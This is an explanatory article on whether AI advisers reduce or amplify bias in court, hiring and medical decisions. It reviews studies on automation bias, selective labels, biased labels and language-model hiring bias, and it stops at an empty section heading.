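# Do AI advisers reduce or amplify bias in institutional decisions?

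## What it means for advice to reduce or amplify bias

Courts, hospitals, employers and public agencies now give many of their staff predictions or recommendations from AI systems but leave the final decision to a person. An AI adviser is any system used this way, from a points score that a clerk could add up by hand to a large language model, which is trained on text and used in chatbots. Researchers disagree about whether the advice makes decisions more accurate and fairer, spreads the model's errors through the institution, or changes little.

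Some of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use "bias" to mean several different things, and because studies seem to contradict each other when they compare different pairs of options.

### A model advises and an official decides

For example, judges in some American courts see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release someone before trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The PSA uses nine facts about the arrested person, mostly criminal history but also age, to score the risks of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It does not use race or gender. A fixed formula turns the three scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail, which the judge is free to ignore.

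"AI" is a generous term for tools like the PSA. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the PSA's weights seem to come from an ordinary logistic regression, with the results rounded to whole numbers. They found only one advanced machine-learning system in use for predicting crime risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) looks at software that flags scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, while the radiologist makes the diagnosis. In hiring, an algorithm screens applicants and a manager chooses whom to interview. In forecasting, an analyst might read a language model's estimate of the probability of a recession next year before settling on their own.

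The usual reason for keeping a human decision-maker is that the person has information the algorithm lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write X for what the file records (age, charges, past convictions), U for what a judge can notice but the file omits, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε for fatigue and vivid but uninformative cues. The algorithm uses only X, while the judge is influenced by all three. Leaving the judge in charge therefore adds both useful information (U) and harmful influences (ε), and it is hard to know beforehand which will have the larger effect.

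### Accuracy, bias, noise and disparity

Accuracy is how often, or how closely, decisions match the truth. The percentage of correct answers can be very misleading. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that predicts nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time.

It also matters which errors an official makes. A judge can impose cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble (a false positive) or release someone who then commits a crime (a false negative). Ben-Michael and colleagues score a way of deciding by adding the two up, with a weight ℓ on the first:

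risk = share of false negatives + ℓ × share of false positives

When ℓ = 1, this is the overall error rate. A court that considers needless bail twice as bad as a missed reoffender would set ℓ = 2. Data can't determine ℓ, so two people who agree on every fact can still rank two systems differently if they choose different values for it.

Systematic bias is error that leans in one direction on average. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Kahneman suspected that noise is the larger of the two in many situations. When researchers gave an insurance company's underwriters identical cases, executives expected the quotes to vary by about 10%, but they varied by around 55%.

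Advice can make a firm's decisions more accurate and more biased at the same time. Suppose the right premium for a policy is 100, and two underwriters quote 90 and 110. Their average is correct, so bias is zero, but noise is 10 and the mean squared error is 100. If both then adopt an AI adviser's figure of 106, noise falls to zero, bias rises to 6 and the mean squared error falls to 36.

Disparity is a difference between groups, either in the decisions they get or in the errors they suffer. It can move separately from everything above. Take an agency that wrongly refuses benefits to some eligible applicants, and two imaginary AI advisers it might bring in:

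| Wrongful refusals among eligible applicants | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials without advice | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| Officials with adviser 1 | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| Officials with adviser 2 | 26% | 26% | 0 points |

Adviser 1 reduces errors in both groups but doubles the gap between them, while adviser 2 eliminates the gap and leaves both groups worse off. Adviser 1 is therefore better for group B, but adviser 2 would look better in a study that reported only the gap.

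Advice debiases an institution if it reduces a systematic error, or an unjustified gap between groups, relative to the same institution without the advice, and it amplifies bias if it increases one. Adviser 1 does both, so whether it "reduces bias" depends on which error or gap is meant. Because the comparison is with the institution without the advice, a biased model can still debias an institution whose staff were more biased.

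Even "the gap" has more than one meaning. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) measures the difference in decisions between people who differ only in their group. Other researchers compare error rates, as in the table, or ask whether people with the same prediction have the same outcomes. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, no model can eliminate the gap on all of these measures at once, except in very unusual circumstances.

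### Three ways of deciding

A full evaluation needs to compare all three of human-alone, human-with-AI and AI-alone decisions. Suppose officials get 70% of cases right unaided and 75% with a model's advice, while the model alone would get 80%. A trial that only compared officials with and without the advice would show that the advice improved accuracy. A trial that only compared the assisted officials with the model would show that the officials' involvement lowered it. Both findings would be correct, but the first would support giving officials the advice, while the second would support letting the model decide alone.

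The third comparison also shows whether there is synergy, meaning that a person and an AI together get better results than either does alone. Without synergy, it may be better to delegate a case entirely to the model or entirely to a person.

Testing the model on its own, as developers usually do first, does not show whether its advice will reduce or amplify bias in decisions. A risk score can predict reasonably well but still less accurately than the judges. Even a score that predicts better than the judges can be useless to them if they override it (decide against its recommendation) in the wrong cases. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, showing the PSA's recommendations to a judge did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Advice can also help even when people do not simply obey it. In a trial reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), child protection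 workers made better choices when they had a risk score, although they did not follow it mechanically.

A fair adviser does not necessarily make decisions fairer. Gillis and colleagues show this with a model of a decision-maker who starts out overestimating the difference between two groups. In a simple numerical example, a manager expects applicants from group A to score 75 on a test and applicants from group B to score 65, when the true average for each is 70. A "fair" adviser that leaves out group membership reports an average of 70. This matches the manager's own overall average, so the manager still believes in a 10-point gap. An adviser that reports each group separately gives 70 for both. If the manager moves halfway towards those figures, the estimates become 72.5 and 67.5, and the gap shrinks to 5 points.

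A further experiment tested this on people, who estimated test-takers' maths performance from their age, gender and education, plus the average score of similar test-takers. When that average pooled men and women, participants rated women lower overall, although the women had in fact done better. When the average was specific to each gender, the difference in ratings was indistinguishable from zero. These are preliminary results from one lab task. Participants also seem to have misread how education relates to women's scores, and there was weaker evidence that they rated women below men with the same profile. The results undercut the common assumption that removing a sensitive variable from the model removes it from the decision, but they don't justify putting gender into every model, and there can be good legal reasons to leave it out.

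### The selective labels problem

It is hard to tell from old cases whether a judge or an algorithm is better at deciding whom to release. A court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge let that defendant go, so there is no outcome to check for those in jail. Past human decisions therefore determine which outcomes anyone can see, a difficulty that Lakkaraju and colleagues named in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

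If judges also use U, the information missing from the file, released defendants are not a reliable guide to how jailed defendants of the same age and record would have behaved. For example, a judge may jail a man after hearing him threaten a witness. If the data don't record the threat, he will look similar to released men who made no such threat. In bail cases, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, the judge sets an amount and the defendant then pays it or does not, so the gaps in the data depend on money as well as on the judge's opinion.

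The problem also arises outside courts. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that made very small loans. When the AI system would have rejected an applicant whom the loan officers approved, the company could easily check the system's judgment against the repayment record. But if the officers had turned down someone the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check.

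Differences between human decision-makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, the most lenient judges release many defendants whom stricter colleagues would have jailed, and their files show the outcomes of those releases. Lakkaraju and colleagues built their method on such differences, but it cannot supply outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judge jails.

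Ben-Michael and colleagues instead randomise whether the judge sees the advice. Suppose that in 1,000 cases without advice, the judge releases 560 people who then stay out of trouble, and that in 1,000 cases with advice, the judge releases 590. Because the cases were assigned at random, both sets contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Whether that unknown number is 700 or 800, releasing 30 more of these people means that about 30 fewer were given cash bail unnecessarily. People who reoffend after release can be counted directly in both sets. The trial can therefore measure the difference in error rates between a judge deciding alone and a judge with AI advice, even though neither error rate is known.

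AI-alone decisions are harder to evaluate, and the answer is usually a range. A researcher can rerun an algorithm on any old case, which is impossible with a judge, but the outcome is still missing wherever the algorithm would have released someone whom the judge did not. Suppose such cases make up 10% of the total. They would raise the algorithm's error rate by 10 points relative to the judge's if all of these people would have reoffended, and lower it by 10 points if none would have. The resulting range is 20 points wide and can easily include zero. D'Amour shows that pooling both halves of a randomised trial narrows the range, because some outcomes missing from one half can be observed in the other.

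Researchers can get a single figure by assuming more. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does this by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded facts, outcomes are missing at random. This is a strong assumption, because a judge who has met the defendant may base the decision on something that was not recorded.

A sentencing judge may consider just punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of reoffending. Scoring that judge only on how well they predict reoffending will count some deliberate choices as mistakes, which economists call the omitted payoff problem. Bail decisions suit research partly because some jurisdictions tell judges to consider only the risk of flight and rearrest.

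### How people misuse advice

Four terms recur in the research on how people respond to advice.

Automation bias is giving automated advice more weight than it deserves, even when other evidence contradicts it. It includes following a wrong recommendation and missing a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Automation neglect means giving automated advice too little weight relative to one's own judgment. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists seemed to underreact this way to AI readings of X-rays.

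Anchoring occurs when a number or answer someone has already seen draws their later estimate toward it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found this effect in jurors and professional judges.

Selective adherence means following advice more often when it agrees with one's stereotypes or prior beliefs. An official who accepts a low rating for a teacher from a stereotyped minority, but questions the same rating for other teachers, introduces bias that was not in the advice.

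The first two are opposite errors, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites evidence that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, and that having to answer for one's decisions reduces it. The paper uses the older term "algorithm aversion" for complying too little.

To call a response automation bias or neglect, one must also know how much weight the advice deserves, and often nobody does. Kovach and colleagues had 377 Americans guess from photographs whether people were over 21, then showed them an AI recommendation and let them revise their answers. Participants revised a good deal when the AI contradicted a confident guess, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a confident guess. For participants who knew nothing about the system's accuracy, there is no single correct amount of revision by which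 to judge whether they revised too much or too little.

### What the different kinds of study can show

In a vignette experiment, people judge written or recorded cases, some with advice and some without. The researcher controls the cases and the advice, and can plant mistakes that would be indefensible with live patients. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers got 19.8% of their ratings right when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% otherwise. For very experienced readers, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%. Automation bias can therefore be very large, even in experts. Such an experiment cannot show how often this bias does damage in a working clinic, where the rate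 of wrong suggestions may be very different from 12 in 40.

Another weakness of crime vignettes is that participants usually see a short list of relevant facts, while real judges get police reports, victim statements and a lot of irrelevant detail. Some studies also told participants immediately whether each prediction was right, which is feedback no judge gets. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this feedback explains why amateurs did so well in one well-known comparison with an algorithm.

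A randomised field trial gives real officials the advice in a random selection of real cases. It provides the best evidence on how advice affects outcomes, because nothing else differs systematically between the cases with advice and those without. But such trials have practical limits. Each covers one tool in one place, sometimes with one judge. The same official normally handles both sets of cases, so habits picked up from the advice may affect decisions made without it. Trials also almost never include an arm in which the AI decides alone. Grimon and Mills could not include one because letting an algorithm decide by itself which families to investigate was legally and practically infeasible, so they had to estimate how it would have done.

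Natural experiments use an accident of policy in place of random assignment. Where a tool changes its recommendation at a cutoff, researchers can compare people just above it with people just below, who are otherwise much alike. This gives credible answers about cases near the cutoff but no direct evidence about the rest. Where a court adopts a tool on a certain date, researchers can compare the periods before and after, though anything else that changed around that date can also affect the comparison. The quality of this work varies a lot. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies of risk assessment tools. It found small falls in incarceration and reoffending, but rated more than half of the studies as at serious risk of bias and called the overall evidence weak.

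The mixed evidence has led to three views. The first is that AI advice corrects institutional bias, because unaided officials are less consistent and more prejudiced than a decent model. The second is that AI advice spreads and hides bias, because one model's errors affect every official who uses it, and the institution can use a seemingly objective system to make its decisions look neutral or to shift the blame for them. The third is that the effect depends on when officials choose to follow the advice, so the same advice can help in one office and do harm or nothing in another.

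## The view that AI advice corrects institutional bias

People who think AI advice corrects bias start from the faults of unaided officials. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Officials are inconsistent. Two judges can treat the same defendant differently, and so can one judge on two different days.
2. Officials give too much weight to salient facts, such as a shocking charge or a confident manner, and too little to dull facts that predict better.
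3. A model applies the same weights to every case.
4. People can measure and repair a model's errors more easily than a person's.

Conclusion: officials who get advice from a model should make better decisions than officials who don't.

Premise 3 holds for a points score or an ordinary statistical model, but a language model can give two different answers to the same question. Consistency is also worth little by itself. A model that recommended jail for every defendant would be perfectly consistent, so the weights have to be reasonable as well as constant. The conclusion also requires officials to follow the advice in roughly the right cases, a premise that supporters of the view often leave unstated.

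### Judges and algorithms in New York

The best-known evidence for the first two premises comes from bail hearings. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to return to court if released, based on the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, this kind of algorithm builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of earlier ones.

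The researchers used differences in judges' leniency to address the selective labels problem. Suppose that lenient judges release 90% of defendants, strict judges release 80%, and both see similar cases. The algorithm ranks the defendants whom the lenient judges released by risk, and the researchers treat the riskiest as jailed until only 80% of the original caseload remains free. The outcomes of those still free are known because the lenient judges released them, so the researchers can compare their record with that of the defendants whom the strict judges released. The algorithm did better than the strict judges at choosing whom else to jail.

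The best-known estimates come from a simulation that re-ranked all the defendants and filled in missing outcomes using released people with similar records. In that simulation, letting the algorithm decide cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, because New York law required bail judges to consider only the risk of flight.

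The simulated gains were also compatible with smaller racial disparities, but only when the researchers constrained whom the algorithm could jail. This constraint made the reduction in crime only a little smaller. The result supports premise 4, since nobody can build such a constraint into a judge.

Another of their results bears more directly on inconsistency. They trained a second model to predict what the judges would decide, and it outperformed the judges. This model reproduces how judges usually respond to the file but omits anything particular to the hearing, whether useful or harmful. Its better performance implies that what judges picked up outside the file made their predictions worse on balance.

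A sceptic can reply that judges who seem to make mistakes are only pursuing other goals. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), the economist Ashesh Rambachan tests for this. Suppose a judge releases one group of defendants who often go on to miss court, and jails another group who would have missed it less often, even on pessimistic assumptions about what they would have done if released. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the New York judges he studied made decisions with a pattern like this that no reasonable preferences, combined with private information, could explain. The test needs an assumption about which facts may affect a judge's preferences. It is also deliberately cautious, so a judge who passes it may still predict badly.

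There is good evidence that many judges mispredict risk, but it comes from simulations in which an algorithm replaces judges instead of advising them. The simulated algorithm is also more elaborate than the simple scores that judges usually see. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a review of six pretrial tools whose area under the curve ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random person who goes on to offend or miss court than to a random person who doesn't, so a coin toss would get 0.5. The tools therefore predict better than chance, but it is not obvious that they predict better than a judge.

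### Recruiters who saw an AI's assessment

Hiring allows more direct tests because a firm can randomise what its recruiters see. The AI's role varies considerably across these experiments, and it gives advice in only some of them.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, an AI system interviewed applicants for four technical jobs and wrote a report rating their skills. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,108 people who finished the interview either to recruiters who saw the report or to recruiters who did not. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiters had picked whom then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it.

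That difference is large but imprecise, with 140 finalists and a standard error of 8.5 points. Each recruiter also worked in only one condition, so some of the gap could be due to better recruiters on one side. Neither group was really unaided, because both saw an automated score for how well each CV matched the job, but these scores bunched near the maximum and could not separate the best applicants. The experiment therefore shows that a more informative AI adviser beat a less informative one.

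People usually cite the second experiment. The first version of Aka and colleagues' paper reported that about 37,000 people applied for a junior developer job, and that 54% of finalists passed when the process included an AI interview, against 34% when it did not. The revised version drops people who applied more than once, which leaves 34,493. But the pass rates come from only 70 finalists, 35 from each group, so the 20-point gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.149). An estimate that adjusts for the finalists' characteristics is larger, at 26 points, and is significant. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1, the company behind the system.

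The AI interview also screened people out, because three quarters of those invited never finished it and recruiters in practice ignored them. Among those who did finish, ranking by the AI's score instead of the CV score favoured younger, less experienced candidates. The third who gained most were 24 years old on average, with 2.7 years of experience, while the third who lost most were 27, with 5.6 years. This may correct a bias towards long CVs or introduce one against experience.

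The first version also followed people on LinkedIn. Five months later, 23% of those who had passed the AI interview had found a new job, compared with 18% of those with top CV scores. This is weak evidence that the AI picked better people, because anyone who finishes a 40-minute interview is probably looking hard for work. In the revised paper, even among people who failed the interview, 21% found new jobs, compared with 16% of those who never finished it.

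In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) had 507 people from the American tech industry, most with hiring experience, rate real applicants for a web developer job. Evaluators who saw names but no AI score gave men an average of 74.5 out of 100 and women 71.6. Evaluators who also saw the AI's scores, which did not differ significantly by gender, rated men only 1.1 points higher, a gap that chance could easily explain. Most of the reduction came from evaluators who said that men are better at web development. They rated women 5.6 points lower than men without the AI score, and only 0.6 points lower with it.

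This is about as close as the hiring evidence gets to showing that advice debiases a decision, but the result is less certain than it first looks. The fall in the average gender gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.22), though the fall at the 90th percentile is (p = 0.02), and that is where employers choose. The gap also disappeared in a third group of evaluators, who saw neither names nor AI scores. An employer could therefore have removed this particular bias by hiding the names, without using AI.

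The evaluators didn't just copy the AI's scores, since only 8% of their ratings were within five points of them. But the AI's scores were low, averaging 31, and they lowered the average human rating from 73 to 56.

### AI that scored or interviewed applicants

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested the argument's premises but not its conclusion. Over 3,000 people applied for three kinds of tech-sector job, and most were invited to record answers to set questions. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then separately scored the same 1,019 interviews. The recruiters received no AI advice, so the study compares humans alone with AI alone.

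The recruiters behaved much as premises 1 and 2 predict. Their marks for later questions had correlations above 0.80 with their mark for the first, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. A good candidate may answer everything well, so high correlations needn't be a mistake. But the recruiters' later marks added almost nothing to their ability to predict who would find a job, while the AI's later marks added something. The recruiters' scores also drifted over the working day and became less predictive. Nearly half of their marks fell between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, which makes it hard to tell candidates apart.

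The recruiters' scores and the AI's would have produced very different shortlists. Men made up 62.9% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42.2% of the AI's. Minorities underrepresented in tech, mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, made up 30% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42% of the AI's.

A one-standard-deviation increase in the AI's score was associated with a 7.2-percentage-point higher chance of having a new job or role a year later, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. With both scores in one model, the difference between them was significant only at the 10% level. Neither predicted much, and the AI's scores explained about 2% of the variation in who found a new job. The vendor trained the tool on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three human experts. As with the imitation judge in New York, much of the tool's advantage may come from averaging human opinions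 and avoiding the lapses in judgment people have on bad days.

Before any scoring began, only 40% of applicants invited to a recorded interview continued, compared with 85% of those who only had to confirm their interest. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the interview. In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, telling applicants that an AI would assess their written answers raised completion among women by about 18 points and lowered it among men by about 13. Whether AI brings more women into the pool seems to depend on what applicants have to do.

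In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI gathered information, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. The jobs were in customer service and the applicants were in the Philippines, according to Poets&Quants' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*. AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18%, and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%, although professional recruiters had not expected the AI to do well.

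Those percentages refer to all applicants, not just those hired. Starts and 30-day stays rose by almost the same proportion, so AI interviews led to more hires, who were about as likely as other hires to stay 30 days. This helps firms that struggle to fill posts. It also suggests that recruiters decide differently when they get fuller or more uniform interviews, but it does not show that a recommendation would improve their decisions.

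### A recommender that favoured men

In the cases discussed so far, the AI has been at least as even-handed as the people around it. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found the reverse at Jobindex, a Danish job portal. Its recruiters search a database of CVs for people to contact about a vacancy, and since 2023 an AI system has first shown them a list of suggestions, which they can skip. The study covers 58,765 vacancies and measures fairness by dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a lower ratio means recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men.

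When recruiters searched on their own without using the list, the ratio was 0.813. If Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top suggestions, it would have been 0.699. When recruiters looked at the list and then searched, it was 0.854, the best of the three. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the system may have learned its bias toward men from a period when recruiters could see names and photos.

Recruitment appeared fairer for vacancies where recruiters used the biased adviser's list, but the list may not have been the cause. Recruiters chose when to look at it, partly according to the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed, and the ratio depends heavily on which jobs are in the sample. Filling more jobs in construction and fewer in nursing would lower it even if nobody's behaviour changed. Where recruiters did use the list, the people they took from it had a ratio of 0.791 and the people they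 found afterwards had one of 0.876, so the improvement came from the people the recruiters added. Seeing the list may have prompted them to look for people it had missed, or these may just have been different jobs.

The Danish case also bears on premise 4, because it shows that a model's errors can go unrepaired even though they are easier to repair than a judge's. Measuring the system's bias took only a log of suggestions and a way to infer gender from first names, yet Jobindex never retrained the system during the 27 months of the study. Elsewhere, even the measurement is incomplete. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of courtroom risk tools check calibration, meaning whether about 10% of the people given a 10% risk reoffend.

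### From a better model to better decisions

Suppose a model really does predict better than the officials it advises. For one kind of official, the advice is then bound to help. Imagine a recruiter who always moves the same fraction of the way towards the model's number. If the recruiter's own estimate is off by 20 points and the model's by 10, then moving halfway leaves an error of at most 15, and less if the two were wrong in opposite directions. In general, if w is the fraction, then

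average squared error with advice ≤ (1 − w) × the official's own + w × the model's

If the model's average squared error is smaller than the official's, the right-hand side is smaller than the official's average squared error for any w above zero. So an official who gives good advice far too little weight still benefits from it, provided they give it the same weight in every case.

Real officials don't move toward a model's advice by a fixed fraction, and many of their decisions are yes or no. Suppose that in 100 such cases an official alone would get 30 wrong and the model would get 20 wrong, with 10 of those errors in common. They disagree in 30 cases, and the model is right in 20 of them. An official who follows the model in a random half of the disagreements makes about 25 errors, fewer than the official would make alone. But an official who follows it only in the 10 disagreements where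 it is wrong makes 40 errors, more than either would make alone.

Advice on yes-or-no decisions raises accuracy only if more than half of the decisions it changes improve. A better model makes that more likely but can't guarantee it. Aka and colleagues cite earlier work in which managers who overrode a job-test score hired people who left sooner. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them.

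Advice can also change how hard people think. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI. If good advice makes officials stop looking for what the file leaves out, it no longer just adds to what they would have known without it, and the sums above don't apply.

Evaluators can also make decisions less fair when they depart from AI advice. In the 2024 experiment, Avery and colleagues found that evaluators gave men and women nearly equal ratings, but were more likely to rate a woman below her AI score than a man below his.

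### What counts as a better decision

Each of these studies needed a measure of success, and the choice affects what a good result means.

| Study | What the AI did | Measure of success | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Replaced judges in a simulation | Fewer missed court dates, or fewer people in jail | A judge's other aims |
| Aka and colleagues | Interviewed applicants and advised recruiters | Passing an interview with a person | How well people did the job |
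| Avery and colleagues (2024) | Advised evaluators | Equal ratings for men and women | Whether the ratings were right |
| Avery and colleagues (2026) | Scored interviews separately | A new job or role within a year | Performance in the job advertised |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Interviewed applicants | Offers, starts and 30 days in the job | Quality of work |
| Kaya and Bogers | Suggested candidates | Equal contact rates for women and men | Suitability for the vacancy |

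If people are poor judges, as this view holds, then passing an interview with a person is a questionable measure of whether AI advice helps. If hiring managers like a certain type of candidate for bad reasons, an AI report that helps recruiters find that type will appear to work. The blind interviews in Aka and colleagues' experiments rule out favouritism towards the AI's picks, but not interviewers' bias towards certain types of candidate.

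Whether a candidate finds a new job is a similarly flawed measure, because it depends on other employers' decisions. If those employers discriminate against women, a scorer with the same prejudice will predict well. In the 2026 experiment, this flaw strengthens the case for the AI, because it scored women and minorities more favourably than the recruiters did and its scores still predicted at least as well as theirs.

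Equal ratings and equal contact rates are measures that don't depend on hiring managers' opinions, but an employer could achieve both by choosing applicants at random. Data on how well people do the job after being hired would settle most of these arguments, but the closest any of these experiments came was counting who was still in the job after 30 days.

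## The view that AI advice spreads and hides bias

Critics of AI advice usually agree that unaided officials are inconsistent and often prejudiced. What worries them is that a model built from those officials' records will learn the same prejudices and repeat them in every office that uses it. The case rests on four claims:

- Models learn biases from their data, or form new ones.
- People who take advice from a biased model copy its bias.
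- Advice changes what officials care about, as well as what they believe.
- A recommendation moves blame away from the official who follows it.

AI advice spreads bias if models are biased and people copy them. Hiding bias also requires laundering the decision, which means making a biased decision look neutral, or shifting the blame for it, by passing it through a system that seems objective.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Randomised experiments show that people copy biased recommendations, and one suggests that a risk score can change how people weigh risk. A natural experiment in Kentucky shows that recommendations affect judges even when they contain little new information, though avoiding blame is only one possible reason. None of these studies shows that advice makes a biased decision look neutral. Critics who make that claim mostly cite scandals, such as the one over childcare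 benefits in the Netherlands.

### Biased labels

A model learns by predicting a recorded outcome, which engineers call the label. Institutions often have no record of the outcome they care about, so they use the closest one they have. For instance, a court may want to know who will commit a crime, but its records only show whom the police arrested.

Suppose 20% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence in a given year. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest half of its offenders, but only a quarter of those in the second. The records will show arrest rates of 10% and 5%, and a model trained on them will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. Testing the model won't reveal the mistake if the test also uses arrests, because its predictions will match the arrest rates.

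Here every outcome is recorded but measures the wrong thing, whereas in the selective labels problem the outcome is missing for some people. Some labels are less prone to this mismeasurement. For example, a court directly observes whether a defendant turns up for trial, so that record depends much less on where the police patrol.

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found that an American healthcare algorithm was racially biased. It predicted what patients would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, quotes the developer's reply that the recommendation was "just one of many data elements" for selecting patients, but this is a good defence only if doctors notice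 the bias and correct for it.

### Bias in language models

A general-purpose language model can be biased without learning from an employer's records, because it has learned associations from an enormous amount of text. The evidence on how it treats job applicants is mixed. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated CV screening and found that some systems discriminated significantly by race and gender, especially against Black men. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, found minimal average discrimination against minorities. But the model they tested weighted the same signs of productivity differently for different groups, which a comparison of averages can miss.

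Even a small bias could matter more in a language model than in a recruiter, because many employers may use the same model or similar ones. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) notes that discrimination used to vary a lot between firms. If ten firms each rejected 80% of applicants for unrelated reasons, only about 11% of people who applied to all ten would be rejected by every firm (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If all ten firms used one model that gave the same answer each time, 80% would be rejected by every firm.

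*Monocultural Biases* tested models from ten providers on multiple-choice hiring questions. Models were 3.6% less likely to hire older workers after post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour, than before it. The rate of "systemic exclusion" ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. The models chose by themselves in a test, so these figures show what could happen to applicants if recruiters simply accepted the models' choices.

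### Stereotypes from chance results

A language model can also form a bias that wasn't in anyone's records. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game that psychologists had tried on people. The player fills 40 vacancies in a fictional city, for jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Each vacancy has one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks one and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, so there are no real differences between the groups.

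People see differences between groups even when there are none. If a Tufa does well as a doctor, they hire another Tufa as the next doctor and never find out that a Weki would have done just as well. Wu and colleagues compare this to police who keep patrolling the same high-crime areas and so keep making their arrests there.

To measure the sorting, the researchers divided the jobs into four classes and calculated the entropy of each group's jobs, which is higher when the group is spread more evenly across the classes. With four classes the maximum is 2, so

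stratification = 2 − average entropy across the groups

A score of 0 means every group is spread evenly across job classes, and a score of 2 means each group has only one class of job. Random hiring scored 0.25, since 40 random choices rarely produce an exactly even spread. People scored 0.84. The leading models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83.

The jobs each group got changed from run to run, so the models were probably reacting to early luck and not to the invented names. Newer and larger models sorted the groups by job more than their predecessors did, although they scored better on BBQ, a standard bias test made up of single questions. The newest models in the experiment date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

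The models may not have been making a mistake. They were told to maximise successful hires, and sorting people by group didn't reduce that number because everyone was equally likely to succeed. The researchers therefore tried a version in which each group was best at one class of job (90% success) and worst at another (75%). After 40 rounds, two models picked the best group for a class of job 26.3% of the time, when guessing would get 25%. But 40 rounds spread over 16 combinations of group and job class gives only two or three observations of each, which is far too few for anyone to tell 90% from 75%.

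Real advisers also usually know more about a person than their group membership. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced stratification by 0.70 on average. Including diversity in the stated objective worked better, bringing stratification below that of random hiring for almost every model. Telling a model to be fair was generally less effective.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that removing the prejudices a model learned in training will make it unbiased. It is most relevant to systems that remember the results of their earlier choices, and less so to tools that score each CV separately. The models also made the hiring decisions themselves, so the experiment does not show what a recruiter would have done with their advice.

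### Copying a biased recommendation

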